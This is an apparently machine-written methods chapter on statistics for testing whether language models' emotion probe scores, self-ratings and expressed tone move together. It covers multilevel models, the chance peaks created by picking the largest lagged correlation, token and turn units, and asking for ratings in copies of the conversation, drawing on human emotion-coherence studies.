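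Small changes to the context can change a model's answers more than repeated sampling does. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open-source models, with the questions in 250 different random orders. Each model could see its earlier answers, so changing the order changed the context for almost every question. Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Most of the experiments ran at temperature 0, where the model always selects the most likely token, so sampling could not explain the variation.

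The studies are compatible because a model can give the same answer 50 times in one context and a different answer after a trivial change. Self-ratings will therefore look very reliable to someone who runs only exact repeats and very unreliable to someone who shuffles the questions.

Tosato and colleagues also compared answers with and without step-by-step reasoning, mostly at temperature 0.6. Reasoning generally made answers vary more from run to run, but most of the models assigned a higher probability to their chosen answer when answering. The researchers attribute this to the model producing a different justification each time and then strongly favoring whichever answer follows from it. The spread of the digit probabilities in one run can therefore be a poor guide to how much the rating would vary across runs.

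Unplanned variation of this sort is noise in a coherence experiment. If shuffling and the emotional differences between prompts each contribute a standard deviation of 0.3 to the ratings, the reliability of a single rating is .5. A true correlation of .9 with a perfectly measured probe score would then be measured as about .64. Using the same wording and question order throughout avoids this noise, but the result applies only to that wording. Varying the wording on purpose and including it in the analysis takes more runs but supports a broader conclusion.

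### A model with two slopes

An experiment with many prompts and several completions of each lets researchers correlate two measures of emotion both across prompts and across completions of the same prompt. These two relationships can differ in strength and even in sign. A multilevel model, a regression for grouped data, estimates both at once.

Let x_ij be the probe score and y_ij the expected rating for completion j of prompt i, and let x̄_i be the average probe score for that prompt. The experimenter splits each probe score into the prompt's average and the completion's deviation from it, a step called centring, and fits

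y_ij = β₀ + β_B·x̄_i + (β_W + b_i)·(x_ij − x̄_i) + a_i + e_ij

- **β_B**, the between-prompt slope, is the difference in average rating between two prompts whose average probe scores are one point apart.
- **β_W**, the within-prompt slope, is the difference in rating between two completions of a typical prompt whose probe scores are one point apart.
- **b_i**, the random slope, is the amount by which prompt i's own slope differs from β_W. The model estimates how widely these amounts are spread.
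- **a_i**, the random intercept, is the amount by which prompt i's ratings are higher or lower than its average probe score predicts.
- **β₀** is the predicted rating for a prompt with an average probe score of zero, and **e_ij** is whatever remains for a single completion.

In the widely used R package lme4, the formula is `rating ~ probe_mean + probe_dev + (1 + probe_dev | prompt)`.

Here is an example with three prompts and three completions of each. To keep the numbers simple, all a_i and e_ij are zero, which they would not be in real data.

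| Prompt | Pairs (probe score, expected rating) | Averages | Slope within the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funeral | (1, 2), (2, 2), (3, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| Commute | (3, 4.5), (4, 5), (5, 5.5) | (4, 5) | 0.5 |
| Wedding | (5, 7), (6, 8), (7, 9) | (6, 8) | 1 |

From one prompt to the next, the average probe score rises by 2 and the average rating by 3, so β_B is 1.5. The slopes within the prompts average 0.5, which is β_W. The random slopes are −0.5 for the funeral, 0 for the commute and +0.5 for the wedding. With β₀ = −1, the model reproduces every rating. For example, it gives −1 + 1.5 × 6 + (0.5 + 0.5) × 1 = 9 for the last wedding completion.

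A single line fitted to all nine points has a slope of 1.3, which describes neither relationship. Someone who saw only the pooled correlation of .95 would not suspect that the rating for the funeral prompt never changes.

Repeated-measures correlation fits a single slope for all the prompts (0.5 here) and gives .77 for the same data. The points for each prompt lie exactly on a line, so the result is below 1 only because the slopes differ between prompts. It is easy to compute, and its result is on the same scale as the correlations in human studies. However, it leaves out the relationship between prompts and cannot distinguish varying slopes from noisy ratings. A multilevel model can estimate that relationship and separate varying slopes from noise, but it needs more data, particularly more prompts, to estimate how much the slopes vary.

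One easy mistake with the multilevel model is to enter the raw probe score x_ij alongside the prompt average, instead of the score's deviation from that average. The software gives no error, but the coefficient of the average then represents β_B − β_W rather than the between-prompt slope β_B. In the example, an experimenter who confuses the two will report a between-prompt slope of 1.0 instead of 1.5.

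The other is to sample too few completions. The average of a few completions is a noisy estimate of a prompt's true average, and the noise pulls the estimate of β_B towards β_W. If λ is the reliability of the prompt averages, the expected estimate is

λβ_B + (1 − λ)β_W

Suppose that probe scores vary as much within prompts as between them, and that the true slope is 1.5 between prompts and 0.5 within them. With 20 completions per prompt, λ is .95 and the expected estimate of the between-prompt slope is 1.45. With one completion per prompt, λ is .5, the expected estimate is 1.0, and the experimenter cannot estimate β_W. An experiment with a thousand prompts and one completion of each still mixes the two relationships, even if its correlation appears precise.

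Because each model's probe has its own scale, the experimenter should divide each component's deviations by their standard deviation before comparing β_W between models. If the experiment includes several characters as well as several prompts, the experimenter should also compute a separate average for each character.

### Self-reports and behaviour in the same or separate conversations

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, applied several of these methods to self-reports and behaviour. They didn't study emotion, but the statistical problem is the same. Eleven models answered questions about their intentions and attitudes, then completed four tasks that measured risk-taking in a card game, willingness to abandon an answer to a moral dilemma after hearing a different opinion, confidence in factual answers, and implicit bias.

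The questions concerned a particular policy, such as relying on independent judgement or deferring when uncertain. Each task had two policies, and the researchers ran each policy under 27 settings that differed in temperature, random seed and system prompt, which gave about 54 pairs of values for each model and task. The questions and the task were in the same conversation in one version and in separate conversations in the other.

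| Task | r in the same conversation | r in separate conversations | Correlation of behaviour between the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in factual answers | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Giving in to another opinion | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

In people, intentions and behaviour correlate at about .47, so the models look about as coherent as people on the second task, but only while the questionnaire is still in the context. This is partly because answering the questionnaire changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict. As the last column shows, several models almost never gave in after answering questions about independent judgement, but gave in 75% to 100% of the time when the questions were in a separate conversation.

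The 54 pairs also mix variation between the two policies with variation within each, like 27 completions from each of two prompts. A large difference between the policies can produce a correlation even if the paired values are uncorrelated within each policy. To check for this, Kocielnik and colleagues subtracted one policy's values from the other's in each setting and correlated the differences. For giving in to another opinion, the correlation fell from .47 to −.02, which suggests that the original correlation came from the difference between the policies. For risk-taking, it rose from .22 to .46.

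They also fitted a regression that splits the self-report into an average and a deviation, with the model as the subject. Their version has a single within-model slope and no random slopes. This matters for confidence in factual answers, where the regression gives a standardised slope of .47 and the average of the models' separate correlations is .67. The models differ widely on this task. In separate conversations, three had correlations between .86 and .97 and seven had correlations of .15 or less, so an average of .53 describes almost none of them.

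In the same regression, ratings of broad personality traits, such as neuroticism, had no relationship with behaviour within models, but models with higher average neuroticism ratings took fewer risks, with a standardised slope of .63. Such a questionnaire would not help to predict how one model's behaviour changes. It might help someone choose between models, though eleven models are few to generalise from.

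The experiment with separate conversations also has a weakness, because each pair of conversations shared only a temperature, a seed and a system prompt. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, but the same random numbers applied to different prompts lead to unrelated texts. The two conversations may have had little in common, which would make a correlation near zero unsurprising. To test this, the researchers gave the models 30 detailed characters to play. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations, but their correlation with giving in to another opinion reached only .09. Weak matching is therefore unlikely to fully explain the low correlation.

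*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports similarly weak results when models had only an abstract description of a situation. Direct self-reports correlated with behaviour at .04. Asking the model to choose between two situations raised the correlation to .22, and asking about a generic subject gave .16. Part of the problem was that on some tests the models denied the behaviour almost every time, which left almost no variation to correlate, as with the identical questionnaire scores.

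### Self-examination vocabulary and activations

*When Models Examine Themselves* (Dadfar, February 2026) compared models' words with their activations across repeated completions of one prompt. Dadfar asked models to make 1,000 numbered observations, called "pulls", of what happens when they process the question "what are you?", and to invent vocabulary for what they found. Each run is one completion, typically 3,000 to 30,000 tokens long. The main experiment used 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B at temperature 0.7.

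For each run, Dadfar counted words from several families, such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular", and computed statistics of the activations at layer 5 of the model's 80 layers. One was the autocorrelation of the activations' overall size, which is high when tokens with large activations tend to follow one another. Runs with more "loop" words had higher autocorrelation (r = .44). Runs with more words like "surge" had a higher peak in activation size (also r = .44).

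In 50 runs of another model, Qwen 2.5-32B, the strongest correlations involved different words. Use of words like "mirror" correlated at .62 with the strength of slow fluctuations in activation size, and use of words like "expand" at .58. Both correlations stayed about the same after Dadfar divided the fluctuations by the length of the run. Use of words like "resonance" correlated at .54 with peak activation size.

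As a control, Dadfar had the models write about topics that call for the same words, such as roller coasters for "loop" and lakes for "mirror", with 25 runs for each word family.

| Word family and statistic | Self-examination (50 runs) | Other topics (25 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama: "loop", autocorrelation | .44 | .05 |
| Llama: "surge", peak size | .44 | .60 |
| Qwen: "mirror", slow fluctuations | .62 | −.09 |
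| Qwen: "expand", slow fluctuations | .58 | −.14 |
| Qwen: "resonance", peak size | .54 | .16 |

Dadfar concludes that all of these relationships except the one for "surge" are specific to self-examination. The control is useful because it shows that the words alone do not always produce the correlation. But two correlations do not necessarily differ just because one is significant and the other is not. The control correlation for "loop" is .05, and with only 25 runs its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.35 to .44, so its upper end is about equal to the self-examination correlation of .44. Comparing the two correlations directly gives p = .10, and the same comparison for "resonance" gives p = .09. The differences for "mirror" and "expand" are clear (p ≈ .002 for each). The evidence that the relationship is specific to self-examination is therefore stronger for Qwen than for Llama,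 although the paper gives most prominence to Llama's "loop" result.

The self-examination runs also all share one prompt, so they differ only through sampling, while the control runs for each word family cover five topics and so differ in prompt too. Essays on electrical surges had a higher average peak than essays on crowds, so some of the .60 for "surge" may come from differences between topics. Such differences could also hide a relationship within topics for the other words. A model with separate slopes for topics and completions would help to distinguish these effects, though 25 runs are few for that.

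Length is another concern because the word counts are totals, and a longer run has room for more of every word. Dadfar tested ten common words against the same statistics for Llama, and "pull" correlated with autocorrelation at .40, almost as strongly as "loop". "Pull" is the prompt's own name for a numbered step, so its count probably reflects the length or format of a run. Dadfar argues that length results from deeper self-examination and so should not be controlled for, and adds that the control essays were longer but showed no relationship. But length can produce a correlation within a condition only if it varies between runs, so it could not have produced one among the roller-coaster essays if they were all about equally long. Reporting the "loop" correlation with length held constant would address this.

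Dadfar also added a direction associated with self-examination to Llama's activations. Words like "shimmer" then became more frequent in some runs. Across 70 pairs of runs, one with the added direction and one without, the change in how often these words appeared correlated at .36 with the change in how variable the activations were. Dadfar calls this a within-subject comparison that controls for individual differences. But all 70 pairs came from the same model and prompt, and two sampled runs are not two measurements of one individual. Subtracting one run from the other controls for little unless the runs in a pair share something that other pairs lack.

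Dadfar chose the word families from earlier runs on other models and matched them to statistics by meaning, but did not register these choices in advance. All nine reported tests remain significant after correction for multiple testing, but the correction cannot account for other word families or statistics that the study might have used.

There is also a simpler explanation for the results. Given the prompt, a run's text determines its activations, so these correlations are between two properties of the same text, how often it uses certain words and what pattern of activations it produces. A run that settles into a repetitive format may contain more words like "recursive" and may also produce steadier activations, even if the model isn't monitoring those activations. Dadfar acknowledges that correlations between runs cannot rule out such causes and proposes checking within single runs whether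 autocorrelation is higher in passages containing "loop" than in the rest of the text.

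## Correlating over time: tokens, turns and lags

A correlation across trials uses one value of each component per trial, so it can't show whether the components changed at the same time within a trial. To test this, an experimenter needs two ordered series from the same subject and must allow for one reacting later than the other. Researchers who study people use cross-correlation, which is the correlation between two series after shifting one of them by a chosen number of steps, called the lag. The calculation works for any two series, including a language model's, but several of the usual settings are based on human physiology.

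### One film and 59 women

In a 2005 study, Mauss and colleagues tested whether feeling, facial behaviour and bodily response change together within individuals, and whether they do so more closely when the emotion is more intense. Fifty-nine female students, on average 19 years old, watched a film with an amusing scene, a sad scene and another amusing scene. They used a dial to rate their amusement from moment to moment, and in another viewing they rated their sadness the same way. Trained coders also rated both emotions in the women's faces from moment to moment. Sensors recorded skin conductance and several cardiovascular measures, which the team combined into one score.

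For each pair of measures, the researchers shifted one series against the other by up to 10 seconds in either direction. They kept each woman's largest correlation, with its sign, and averaged these over the group.

| Feeling | With the face | With skin conductance | With the cardiovascular score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amusement | .73 | .51 | .22 |
| Sadness | .74 | −.39 | .00 |

Skin conductance rose with amusement and fell with sadness, but these are probably the same finding. The film alternated between the two emotions, so if the women's sweat glands were more active in the funny scenes than in the sad one, both correlations would appear.

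The women also differed widely around these averages. The individual correlations between sadness and skin conductance had a mean of −.39 and a standard deviation of .61. With that much spread, they cannot all have been negative, so some women must have sweated more as they felt sadder. Women with higher coherence felt and showed more amusement, but the researchers found no such pattern for sadness.

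The correlation of .74 between feeling and face is the highest in the nine studies that measured people continuously. The film may have raised it, because two strongly contrasting moods make both series vary widely. But the film can't be the whole explanation, because Zerwas and colleagues (2023) also used a film with an amusing scene, a sad one and another amusing one, and found .49 in a group of women with an average age of 47. When the same women gave a stressful speech, the correlation was .17.

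### From two recordings to one correlation

The 2024 review by Mauss and colleagues gives practical advice on the procedure, which comes down to five steps.

1. Record both components during the emotion, at the same moments.
2. Choose a resolution, usually one value per second.
3. Smooth each series, for instance by averaging over three seconds, because sharp changes from one second to the next are mostly noise.
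4. Choose a lag window, usually from −10 to +10 seconds, and calculate the correlation at each lag. This gives 21 correlations.
5. Select one of the 21 as the subject's coherence, then average over subjects.

At lag k, the calculation pairs the first series at moment t with the second series at moment t + k, so a positive lag means that the second series comes later. Suppose a feeling lasts two seconds and the skin responds two seconds afterwards:

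| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

At lag 0 the correlation is −.33, even though the second series is an exact copy of the first, shifted by two steps. At lag +2 the six remaining pairs all match, so the correlation is 1.

Researchers justify the ten-second window on the grounds that theorists often put the length of an emotional episode at one to ten seconds, and that some bodily responses, such as skin conductance and finger temperature, are slow. Others base the window on the data. If a series rises and falls regularly, they set the window to the length of one cycle so that the rhythm is less likely to produce a misleading peak.

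Zerwas and colleagues tested different resolutions and windows using a five-minute film clip, with 100 to 117 participants for each pair of measures. They first varied the resolution, then kept it at one second and varied the window.

| Setting | Pair | 1 s | 2 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Feeling with face | .47 | .47 | .47 | .40 | .40 |
| Resolution | Feeling with skin conductance | .40 | .39 | .41 | .42 | .45 |
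| Lag window (either way) | Feeling with face | .41 | .43 | .45 | .47 | .48 |
| Lag window (either way) | Feeling with skin conductance | .37 | .37 | .38 | .40 | .42 |

Coherence for the two heart measures stayed between −.03 and −.09 at every resolution. Facial coherence dropped at resolutions of ten seconds or coarser, presumably because expressions come and go faster than that. Skin conductance coherence did not drop and was significantly higher at 15 seconds, perhaps because skin conductance changes slowly and averaging makes it more reliable. Mauss and colleagues recommend one second, mainly because no other resolution was clearly better and most earlier researchers used it.

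The evidence for their other claim, that the ten-second window is a good choice, is weaker than it looks. A ten-second window includes every lag in a one-second window, so its largest correlation, ignoring the sign, can only be the same or larger. When most people's correlations are positive, a wider window will therefore almost always raise the average. An increase from .41 to .47 could mean that some faces lag several seconds behind the feeling, or only that the researchers had 21 correlations to choose from instead of three.

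### What happens when researchers keep the largest correlation

The review lists five ways to reduce the 21 correlations to one number. A researcher can take the average, the most positive, the most negative, the largest absolute value, or the correlation with the largest absolute value, keeping its sign. Mauss and colleagues recommend the last two because nobody knows the true lag, an average would hide a quick response, and picking the most positive or most negative correlation assumes the direction of the relationship in advance.

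However, the largest of 21 correlations is rarely close to zero, even for series that have nothing to do with each other. Take two unrelated series of 180 independent points, about three minutes of data at one point per second. At any one lag, the correlation has an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 1). That is .076 here, allowing for the few points that shifting removes. The largest of 21 independent draws from a standard normal distribution, ignoring signs, averages 2.19. The largest correlation will therefore average about

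2.19 × .076 = .17

A ten-turn conversation has only ten pairs of numbers at lag 0 and seven at lag 3. The normal approximation is poor for so few pairs. Under the exact distribution of r at each lag, the largest of the seven correlations from lag −3 to lag +3 averages .62.

| Unrelated series | Average size of r at lag 0 | Average size of the largest r | The largest r exceeds this 5% of the time |
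|---|---|---|---|
| 180 points, 21 lags | .06 | .17 | .23 |
| 10 turns, 7 lags | .27 | .62 | .85 |

If this procedure were applied to ten-turn conversations using absolute correlations, random numbers would appear more coherent than people, whose average for feeling and behaviour is .49. A significance test against zero would not reveal the problem, because absolute values are never negative. With 59 subjects and 180 points, the chance average of .17 would be more than 30 standard errors above zero.

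Keeping the signs helps with the group average, because chance peaks are as often negative as positive and cancel out, but it doesn't help with individual subjects. If the measures were unrelated, the selected correlations from ten-turn conversations would average zero but have a standard deviation of about .64, so a researcher could easily conclude that some conversations are strongly coherent and others strongly the reverse.

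The Japanese study by Saito, Sato and Yoshikawa (2023) shows how much the choice matters in real data. Fifty-six adults watched five film clips and rated how pleasant they felt while sensors recorded activity in the muscle that draws the brows into a frown. The 2024 review by Mauss and colleagues gives the average correlations from two analyses of these recordings.

| Film clip | Sign kept | Sign dropped |
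|---|---|---|
| Anger | −.33 | .47 |
| Sadness | −.07 | .37 |
| Neutral | −.06 | .30 |
| Contentment | −.02 | .35 |
| Amusement | −.08 | .26 |

Sadness shows almost no coherence (−.07) when the correlations keep their signs, but .37 when the signs are dropped. The neutral clip also reached .30 with the signs dropped, so at most .07 of the .37 has anything to do with sadness. Only anger stands out both with and without the signs.

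Dropping the signs may not account for the whole gap. Squaring a correlation removes its sign, so the average squared correlation should be the same in both analyses. But for sadness, the means and standard deviations in the review give about .07 in one analysis and .16 in the other. Either the analyses also differed in some other way, or the standard deviations, some of which the reviewers calculated from standard errors, are inaccurate.

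The Cypriot study, *Testing emotion response coherence assumptions*, found a similar pattern. Constantinou, Vlemincx and Panayiotou (2023) had 79 people watch neutral, pleasant and unpleasant clips. They took the largest correlation between pleasantness and heart rate, ignoring its sign. According to the review, it averaged .30 for the neutral clips, .27 for the unpleasant ones and .32 for the pleasant ones, so emotional content made practically no difference. They concluded that only the link between feeling and facial expression was stronger during emotional films. For the frown muscle, the correlation went from −.10 in the neutral clips to −.47 in the unpleasant ones.

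Even the .13 correlation between feeling and behaviour in conversation, which looked like the fairest human comparison for a chat with a language model, may be due in large part to selection. Butler and colleagues (2014) kept the most positive correlation for positive behaviour and the most negative for negative behaviour, so chance always pushed the result in the expected direction. For two unrelated series of 180 independent points, the most positive of 21 correlations averages .14. Some of the coherence was probably real, because people told to suppress their emotions showed less of it than the control group.

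These chance values assume independent points, but neighbouring seconds usually resemble each other. A real series therefore has a smaller effective sample size (the number of independent observations that would carry as much information), which makes chance correlations at each lag larger.

The simplest remedy is to choose the lag before looking at the data. If the right lag is unknown, the experimenter can find it in half of the subjects and calculate coherence at that lag in the other half, where a chance peak is unlikely to recur. Choosing a separate lag for each person is somewhat justified because bodies respond at different speeds, but there is much less reason to choose one for each conversation with the same language model.

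### Tokens, sentences and turns

To correlate measurements over time in a language model, the experimenter first has to choose a unit to replace the second, such as the token, the sentence or the turn. Martorell and Bianchi limited each reply to 256 tokens and asked for no more than five sentences, so the model's side of a ten-turn conversation has at most 2,560 tokens and, if the model complies, at most 50 sentences.

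| Moment | Probe score | Expressed text | Self-rating | Largest number in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Yes | Hardly, since most single tokens have no tone | No | 2,560 |
| Sentence | Yes, as an average | Yes | Impractical | 50 |
| Turn | Yes, as an average or at a chosen token | Yes | Yes | 10 |

Measuring at every **token** gives the most data. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, tracked emotion token by token in Llama 3.2 3B. To get a direction for each of ten emotions, they averaged the model's activations over 400 short descriptions of situations and subtracted the average for all ten emotions. They then had the model write 200 replies of one or two sentences to people describing such situations. At each generated token, they measured the cosine similarity between the activations and the direction for the user's emotion. Cosine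 similarity works like a probe score but ignores the size of the activations.

The similarity generally decreased towards the end of a reply. In a separate comparison of whole texts, it averaged .239 for the user's message and .125 for the reply. The drop was largest for "furious" and "angry", but the similarity rose for "grateful".

The direction represents the user's emotion, and a good reply to a furious person isn't furious. Its decline within replies may only reflect how such replies usually go, with sympathy first and advice afterwards, rather than an emotion fading. Anything else that declines over the course of a reply would correlate with it.

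Tokens are also less uniform than seconds, since one may be "died" and the next a comma. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) examined which tokens in ordinary documents score highest on emotion directions. These were meaningful words more often than for random directions, but many were punctuation, names or numerals. In one set of ten directions, eight had their highest score on the same numeral in the same document. One possible reason is that models partly summarise a passage's sentiment at uninformative tokens such as punctuation marks, so the highest-scoring token isn't necessarily the one that expresses the emotion.

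This makes lags in tokens hard to interpret. If a sad word occurs in the middle of a sentence and the probe score drops at the full stop, the cross-correlation may peak at a lag of six tokens only because the full stop came six tokens after the word. There is also no theoretical reason to choose a window of ten tokens, which is about half a sentence, and different models split the same text into different tokens. Numbered lists and other repetitive formats can create peaks at a lag equal to the length of one item.

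Token-level series are still useful for finding where in a text a score changes, or for comparing two probes, since both have a value at every token. The sentence is usually a better unit for comparing a probe with the emotional tone of the text. Averaging the scores over a sentence smooths out the spikes at commas and numerals, and a person or another model can rate the sentence's tone. The rater should see only the text up to the end of that sentence, because someone who knows that a story ends badly may rate its cheerful opening as ominous.

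The drawback is that a text may have too few sentences for a correlation, and five is too few. Thirty is workable, but a correlation of .5 would still have a 95% confidence interval of about .17 to .73, even assuming the sentences are independent.

The **turn** is the only one of the three at which all the components are easy to measure. Each turn also corresponds to an event, because a new user message can change the situation as a new scene in a film does. The measures can trend across turns, too. In Martorell and Bianchi's conversations, probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell by an average of 0.33 to 0.63 standard deviations between the first and tenth turns, while self-ratings of the same states rose. Opposite trends like these can make the correlation within a conversation negative even if the two measures move together from one turn to the next.

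A conversation with ten ratings has only ten observations, even if a smooth curve drawn through them gives a value for each of its 2,000 tokens. Emotion researchers sometimes interpolate in this way with slow bodily measures such as heart rate, which has a new value only about once a second. But a program that treats the 2,000 interpolated ratings as separate observations will report far too narrow a confidence interval.

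### Tokens that the user wrote

A probe scores every token in the context, including the user's. Whether to include the user's tokens in the analysis depends on the role the user's messages play in it.

The user's messages don't belong in a series meant to describe the model's own behaviour, because the model didn't write them. Including them can also create a spurious correlation. Suppose an unhappy user writes to a cheerful assistant. The text's sentiment and the probe score are both low during each user message and higher during each reply. The regular change of speaker makes the two measures correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated within the messages and within the replies. This is the same problem as with subjects A, B and C, but with two speakers instead of three subjects.

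The user's messages can serve as a separate series, like the film in human studies. An experimenter can rate the tone of each message and check how soon the probe score and the reply's tone change in response. If both change in the same turn, the user's message may account for all of their correlation at lag 0.

Bollepally and colleagues measured a model's attention, the weight it gives each earlier token when it processes the current one, as it wrote replies. On average, 5.8% of the attention went to the user's message and 14.7% to the part of the reply already written. The rest went to the instructions, the formatting and a marker at the start of the text. Within the user's message, tokens related to the emotion received 1.89 times as much attention as the others. The team stresses that attention doesn't show what caused the output, and the percentages depend on how long each part of the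 context is. Still, the percentages fit the idea that a reply, once started, becomes an important part of its own context.

### What a positive or negative lag can mean

In people, feelings and facial expressions may influence each other continuously, and a delay between them may mean only that one responds slowly. The order of events is stricter in a language model, because the activations at each position depend only on the token at that position and the tokens before it. The model uses these activations to choose the next token, which then affects the activations at every later position.

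Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that earlier turns affect later ones through the context, not through any lasting change in the model. This process has no equivalent of the seconds that sweat takes to reach the skin, so the main reason for a wide lag window does not apply. Delays still occur within the text, since a reply may respond to something only in its third sentence.

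If the probe score is the first series and the tone of the text is the second, a positive lag means that the text comes after the score. If the correlation peaks at a positive lag, the activations may have influenced what the model wrote next, and the later text can't have influenced the earlier score. But both may also have a common cause earlier in the conversation. If a user writes that their dog has died, the score may drop immediately and the condolences may follow a sentence later, even if the probe measures something that doesn't affect the model's choice of words.

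At a negative lag, the text comes first, so a peak there suggests that the activations respond to words already in the context, including the model's own. The later activations can't have affected the earlier text, though a common cause is possible here too. Each lag therefore rules out one direction of influence, which a lag in human data can't do. The peak will often be broad and cover both sides of zero, because activations affect the text and the text affects later activations.

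Lag 0 also needs care, because the model computes the activations at position 20 from tokens 1 to 20 and uses them to choose token 21. Pairing the score at position 20 with token 20 measures how the model represents a word already in the text, while pairing it with token 21 measures the link to the word the model is about to write. A program that stores scores and tokens in two lists can easily misalign them by one position, which changes what the correlation measures without causing an error message.

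Averaging can destroy this order. An average over a whole reply mixes early activations with late ones, so the correlation between a reply's average score and its overall tone includes influence in both directions. A smoothing average centred on the current token also includes later tokens. Averaging over only the current and earlier tokens avoids this.

Self-ratings also raise the question of how information about an earlier state could reach the rating. Suppose a low probe score in turn 3 goes with a low self-rating in turn 4. The model might have some internal access to its earlier state, or it might again be rating the mood of its own text, here a gloomy reply in turn 3. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, doesn't count the second route as introspection and gives the example of a model that notices it has been manipulated because its own earlier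 responses look unusual. A lagged correlation can't distinguish the two routes, so the experimenter has to change the activations while leaving the text alone, or change the text.

The way the experimenter collects the ratings matters for negative lags. Martorell and Bianchi asked for each rating in a separate copy of the conversation and didn't carry the question or the answer over into the next turn. If a rating in turn 3 correlates with a probe score in turn 4, the rating can't be the cause, because the model never had it in its context. If the questions stay in the conversation, it can be. (Asking may also disturb the very state it is meant to measure.)

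The researchers generated most of the models' conversations through an online service, then fed the finished text to local copies to measure the activations. Later tokens don't affect earlier activations, so this would give practically the same scores as measuring during generation if the models were identical. But the local copies' weights were reduced to 4 bits each to save computing power. Strictly speaking, the scores show how a slightly different model represents the text, so a positive lag is weaker evidence that the activations influenced the words.

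### When a conversation is too short for lags

Ten turns are too few to search for a lag in a single conversation. The table below gives the average size of the largest correlation across lags from −3 to +3 for two unrelated series, assuming independent turns.

| Turns | Largest of seven correlations |
|---|---|
| 10 | .62 |
| 20 | .41 |
| 50 | .25 |
| 100 | .17 |

Turns in real conversations are not independent. In Martorell and Bianchi's data, the median correlation between probe scores at the first token of consecutive replies was .50. Part of this correlation may come from differences between topics, since a conversation about a rejected job application can have lower scores throughout than one about a holiday. But to the extent that a score carries over from one turn to the next, a conversation has fewer independent points than turns, and chance correlations are larger than those in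 the table.

Smoothing makes it worse. A three-second average hardly shortens a five-minute film, but a three-turn average of ten turns leaves about three separate values.

With short conversations, it is better to choose one lag in advance and combine many conversations. Lag 0 is the obvious choice if the experimenter asks for a self-rating after each reply and compares it with the average probe score for that reply. Even at lag 0, the score comes before the rating. If there is reason to expect a delay of one turn, the experimenter can use lag 1, where a hundred ten-turn conversations provide 900 pairs. Subtracting each conversation's average score and average rating keeps differences between topics out of the result. If the lag was chosen beforehand, 900 pairs are enough to detect a weak relationship that no single conversation could show.

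Longer conversations allow more lags to be tested, but they are also more likely to change partway through. A model may drift from one character to another over a hundred turns, and the lag that fits the first half may not fit the second. An experimenter who needs a long series might do better with a long text on a single subject, treating each sentence as a moment and leaving self-ratings out of that part of the experiment.

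## Asking for self-ratings without changing the state

Asking people to rate an emotion can change the emotion, an effect psychologists call measurement reactivity. With a language model, an experimenter can ask for the rating in a copy of the conversation, which leaves the original unchanged. It is harder to keep the question from changing the state in the copy, because the model processes the question before giving its rating.

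### People who are asked and people who are not

Someone who has to keep judging how sad they are may respond to a film differently from someone who just watches it. For their 2005 film study, Mauss and colleagues therefore compared people who used a rating dial with people who didn't. After a short practice with the dial, the two groups differed little or not at all in their bodily responses and behaviour.

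This suggests that the dial doesn't change how strongly people respond, but it could still change when they respond, which also affects coherence. Two groups can smile equally often even if the dial makes one of them smile a second later. Because only one group gave ratings, an experimenter can't compare the groups' coherence between feeling and face, but could compare the correlation between face and skin conductance, which can be calculated for both.

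A questionnaire had a larger effect in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion* (Kassam and Mendes, 2013). Participants counted backwards in steps of 7 or 13 while an evaluator criticised them over an intercom. The evaluator sounded annoyed and incompetent to provoke anger in one group, and gave another group the same criticism in a warm tone so that they would blame themselves and feel shame. A control group did the arithmetic alone with a computer, without criticism. Half of each group filled in a questionnaire about their feelings before and after the task. The other half answered the same number of questions about technology, such as how often they used a webcam.

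The researchers then measured cardiovascular responses during a second task and compared them with resting values. Among the angry participants, the two halves differed sharply.

| Change from rest in angry participants | Asked about feelings | Asked about technology |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac output (blood pumped per minute) | +0.35 | +1.74 |
| Resistance of the blood vessels | +159 | −105 |

In the anger group, people who answered questions about technology showed the usual pattern in experiments on anger: the heart pumped much more blood and the vessels relaxed. In those who reported their feelings, the heart pumped only slightly more blood and the vessels tightened. Reporting feelings made no significant difference to either measure in the shame and control groups.

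The groups were small (15 to 19 people), and the questionnaire was more intrusive than a dial. It listed 14 feelings and ten statements, including "I am losing my temper", which could give an angry person something to brood over. Kassam and Mendes think brooding is a likely explanation, but they did not test it. Their comparison also can't show the effect of answering questions in general, because every participant answered some.

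An effect on anger but not on shame makes it harder to compare the coherence of the two emotions. If anger turned out to be less coherent than shame, asking for self-ratings might be the cause.

One remedy is cued recall, which Mauss and colleagues recommend for tasks that leave no hand or attention free for a dial. For example, participants watch a video of themselves giving a stressful speech and use the dial to rate how they felt at each moment. Their ratings can't affect the speech because it is already over. But the participants know how it ended, and they may not remember the middle accurately.

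### Asking in a copy of the conversation

With a language model, the experimenter can go back to the middle of a conversation and ask there, before the model has any information about how it continues. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, the first version of their study, used this method and kept it for the newest version, *Don't Ask*. It works as follows:

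1. Let the user and the model finish the conversation without any rating questions.
2. Make a copy that ends after the model's first reply.
3. Add a message to the copy, such as "could you rate how happy you are right now, from 0 to 9?"
4. Record the probability of each digit and discard the copy.
5. Go back to the original for the next question or the next turn.

Each copy of the conversation contains one rating question and no earlier ratings, so the model has no previous answer to match, whereas a person who said "7" three times may say it again to be consistent. Four questions at each of ten turns require 40 copies, and the order of the questions makes no difference.

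Leaving the questions in the conversation can change the model's later behaviour considerably, as it did in the experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues.

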